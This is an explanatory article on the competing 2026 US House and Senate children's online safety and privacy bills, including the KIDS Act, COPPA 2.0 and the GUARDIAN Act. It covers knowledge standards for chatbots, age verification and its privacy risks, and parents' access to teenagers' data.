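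Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors the Senate bill, treated the duty of care as non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate". He also worried that lobbyists would exploit the differences between the two versions. Blackburn was talking with the White House about combining her bill with preemption of some state AI laws.

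Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, feared that social media companies would use the House bill to get lawsuits dismissed, including ones like those they had recently lost in New Mexico and California. Pallone told the House that the bill was written to let such suits continue. The bill does preserve state laws on contracts, product liability and other civil wrongs, along with any state law that protects minors better. But it also provides that its section on harms does not impose a duty of care, and companies' lawyers would probably cite that clause as evidence that Congress had considered such a duty and rejected it.

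Outside groups were divided too. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the House bill, while *Vote Recommendation*, from the advocacy group Issue One and more than 90 children's safety organisations, urged members to reject it. Some House Democrats voted for the bill mainly to keep it moving. Kim Schrier, who had criticised the SECURE Data Act, supported the KIDS Act but called for talks with the Senate to produce a duty of care. Not all of the 267 members who voted for the bill were therefore satisfied with its text.

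On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four children's safety bills of its own, covering addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. KOSA was among them. The Senate had not taken up the KIDS Act by the start of September. Unless both chambers pass the same text before 3 January 2027, all these bills will lapse.

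The privacy rules caused little of this dispute. The two chambers' versions are similar enough that negotiators could probably reconcile them quickly, but the House attached its version to a package that several senators oppose for other reasons.

### What a company must know

The privacy bills differ on how much a company must know about a user's age before the rules apply. Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot, "My seventh-grade teacher wants two more paragraphs. Can you write them?" American seventh-graders are usually 12 or 13. The table shows how four standards would apply to this message.

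| Law or bill | What triggers the duties | Result for this message |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA today | "Actual knowledge" that the user is under 13 | Probably no duties, since the user has not given her age |
| Senate's COPPA 2.0 | Actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" | Duties are likely if her other messages also point to a child |
| KIDS Act, for privacy and chatbots | Actual knowledge, or the company "should have known" | Duties apply if a reasonably diligent company would have worked out that she is a minor |
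| KIDS Act, for data brokers | Actual knowledge or "willful disregard" | A broker that bought the chat has duties only if it believed she was probably a minor and avoided finding out |

Under current law, a company's duties can depend on whether its chatbot asks about a user's age. FTC guidance treats the answer to "What grade are you in?" as a possible source of actual knowledge that the user is a child, so a company can reduce its duties by not asking.

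The readings of the two KIDS Act standards come from the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), and no court has applied them to this bill. The House's "should have known" test seems somewhat stricter than the Senate's. The Senate's wording focuses on the circumstances in front of the company, while the House's could also cover facts the company would have discovered by looking. In practice the difference may be small, because a chatbot's software already processes every word the user types, and language models are good at guessing ages from text. The Senate bill would require the FTC to publish guidance on its standard within 180 days, according to LegisLetter's *Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act*. The House bill has no equivalent.

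A single message that sounds like a child's is weak evidence of the user's age under any of these tests, because the user might be a novelist writing dialogue or a mother typing for her son. But if the user asks for help with algebra and spelling every weekday afternoon, a company would struggle to claim it had no idea that the user was a child.

A company also needs to know roughly how old each user is. Under the House bill, a 13-year-old is a child, so a parent must consent. Under the Senate bill, a 13-year-old is a teenager and can consent herself, but a 12-year-old classmate cannot. The KIDS Act makes this harder by setting different ages for different duties. A company with both a chatbot and a social network would have to recognise users under 13, 14, 17 and 18.

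### Checking everyone's age

A company that must treat children differently has to find out which of its users are children, which may mean checking the adults as well. Joe Mullin of EFF makes this argument in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026). He expects that most services will be unable to trust the ages users give and will have to collect more information before any lawsuit arises. They could ask for driving licences or passports, scan faces, or use software that estimates age from a person's activity. The R Street Institute's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market perspective, and notes that platforms could instead apply the children's settings to everyone, though this would make their services less useful.

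The sponsors can point to clauses in both the online safety section and the privacy section under which companies do not have to verify ages. Under another clause, companies do not have to collect any information about age that they do not already collect in the normal course of business. Only websites on which more than a third of the material is pornographic would have to check ages. These clauses would stop the FTC from punishing a chatbot company merely because it had no age check. But the FTC could still punish the company for failing to protect a girl it should have recognised as a minor, and an age check would be the company's most obvious defence. The sponsors are therefore right that the bill would not require chatbot companies to check ages, but EFF is probably right that companies would do so anyway.

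The bill would bar pornographic websites from using age-check data for anything else or keeping it longer than strictly necessary. But it sets no such limits on the data other companies collect from adults when they check ages, because it does not officially require those companies to do so. This data can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Many of those users had submitted the documents to prove their age.

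Age checks are spreading without a new law. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the hours when they are active. Adults it misjudges can confirm their age with a selfie. In February the FTC encouraged companies to adopt age verification in return for less scrutiny, according to R Street. Age checks can conflict with COPPA because a company may collect a child's face scan before it knows it needs a parent's permission.

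An age check could reduce the privacy of the woman with multiple sclerosis. She can now open a chatbot account with an email address that does not contain her name. If the company required a passport or a face scan, it or its contractor would hold proof that she had asked about her symptoms. If the company instead estimated her age from her messages, she would not have to provide either, but the company would have to analyse what she wrote.

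Courts may limit mandatory age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites. But the Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied a stricter test to other limits on minors' access to online platforms and struck them down, because minors and adults both have a right to receive lawful speech.

Companies would have much less need to know users' ages if the same privacy rules covered adults. A company that could not target advertising at anyone, or keep anyone's conversations longer than the service required, could follow those rules without knowing a user's age, though it would still need to know when to ask for a parent's consent. Lawmakers can agree to protect children partly because the rules leave adults out, but limiting the rules to children gives companies a reason to identify everyone.

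### Parents' access to teenagers' data

Many adults readily agree that a stranger should not have a child's data, but they disagree more about whether the child's parents should. On 1 September 2026 a House subcommittee approved the GUARDIAN Act by voice vote over Democratic opposition. Roll Call's *Panel punts kids' social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) describes how the sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, removed a proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16 to "legislate where consensus exists".

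Under the amended bill, a social media platform would need a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone under 16, and new consent after major design changes. A parent could withdraw consent at any time, and the platform would then have to close the account and delete the data. The parent could first download a full record of the data.

Pallone objected that the download could expose teenagers' private conversations to parents who might harm them, and mentioned LGBTQ teenagers who look for support online. He said the GUARDIAN Act "directly contradicts" the KIDS Act. The bills do conflict here, because the KIDS Act would let 14- and 15-year-olds control their own data, while the GUARDIAN Act would give that control to their parents. The KIDS Act also provides that nothing in it requires the disclosure of a minor's messages or search history.

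Houchin argues that parents are responsible for their children and cannot protect them from what they cannot see. A father who suspects that an adult is grooming his 14-year-old daughter has a strong reason to read her messages. But a father who is himself a danger to his daughter would have the same right to read them, and a platform cannot reliably tell the two apart. A narrower bill might let parents close an account and delete its data but not read it, which would keep most of the control Houchin wants.

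Democrats also asked whether the bill would lead platforms to demand identity documents or face scans. Houchin pointed to the bill's security requirements for data used to determine a user's age. Those requirements would make a leak less likely, but platforms would still collect the data.
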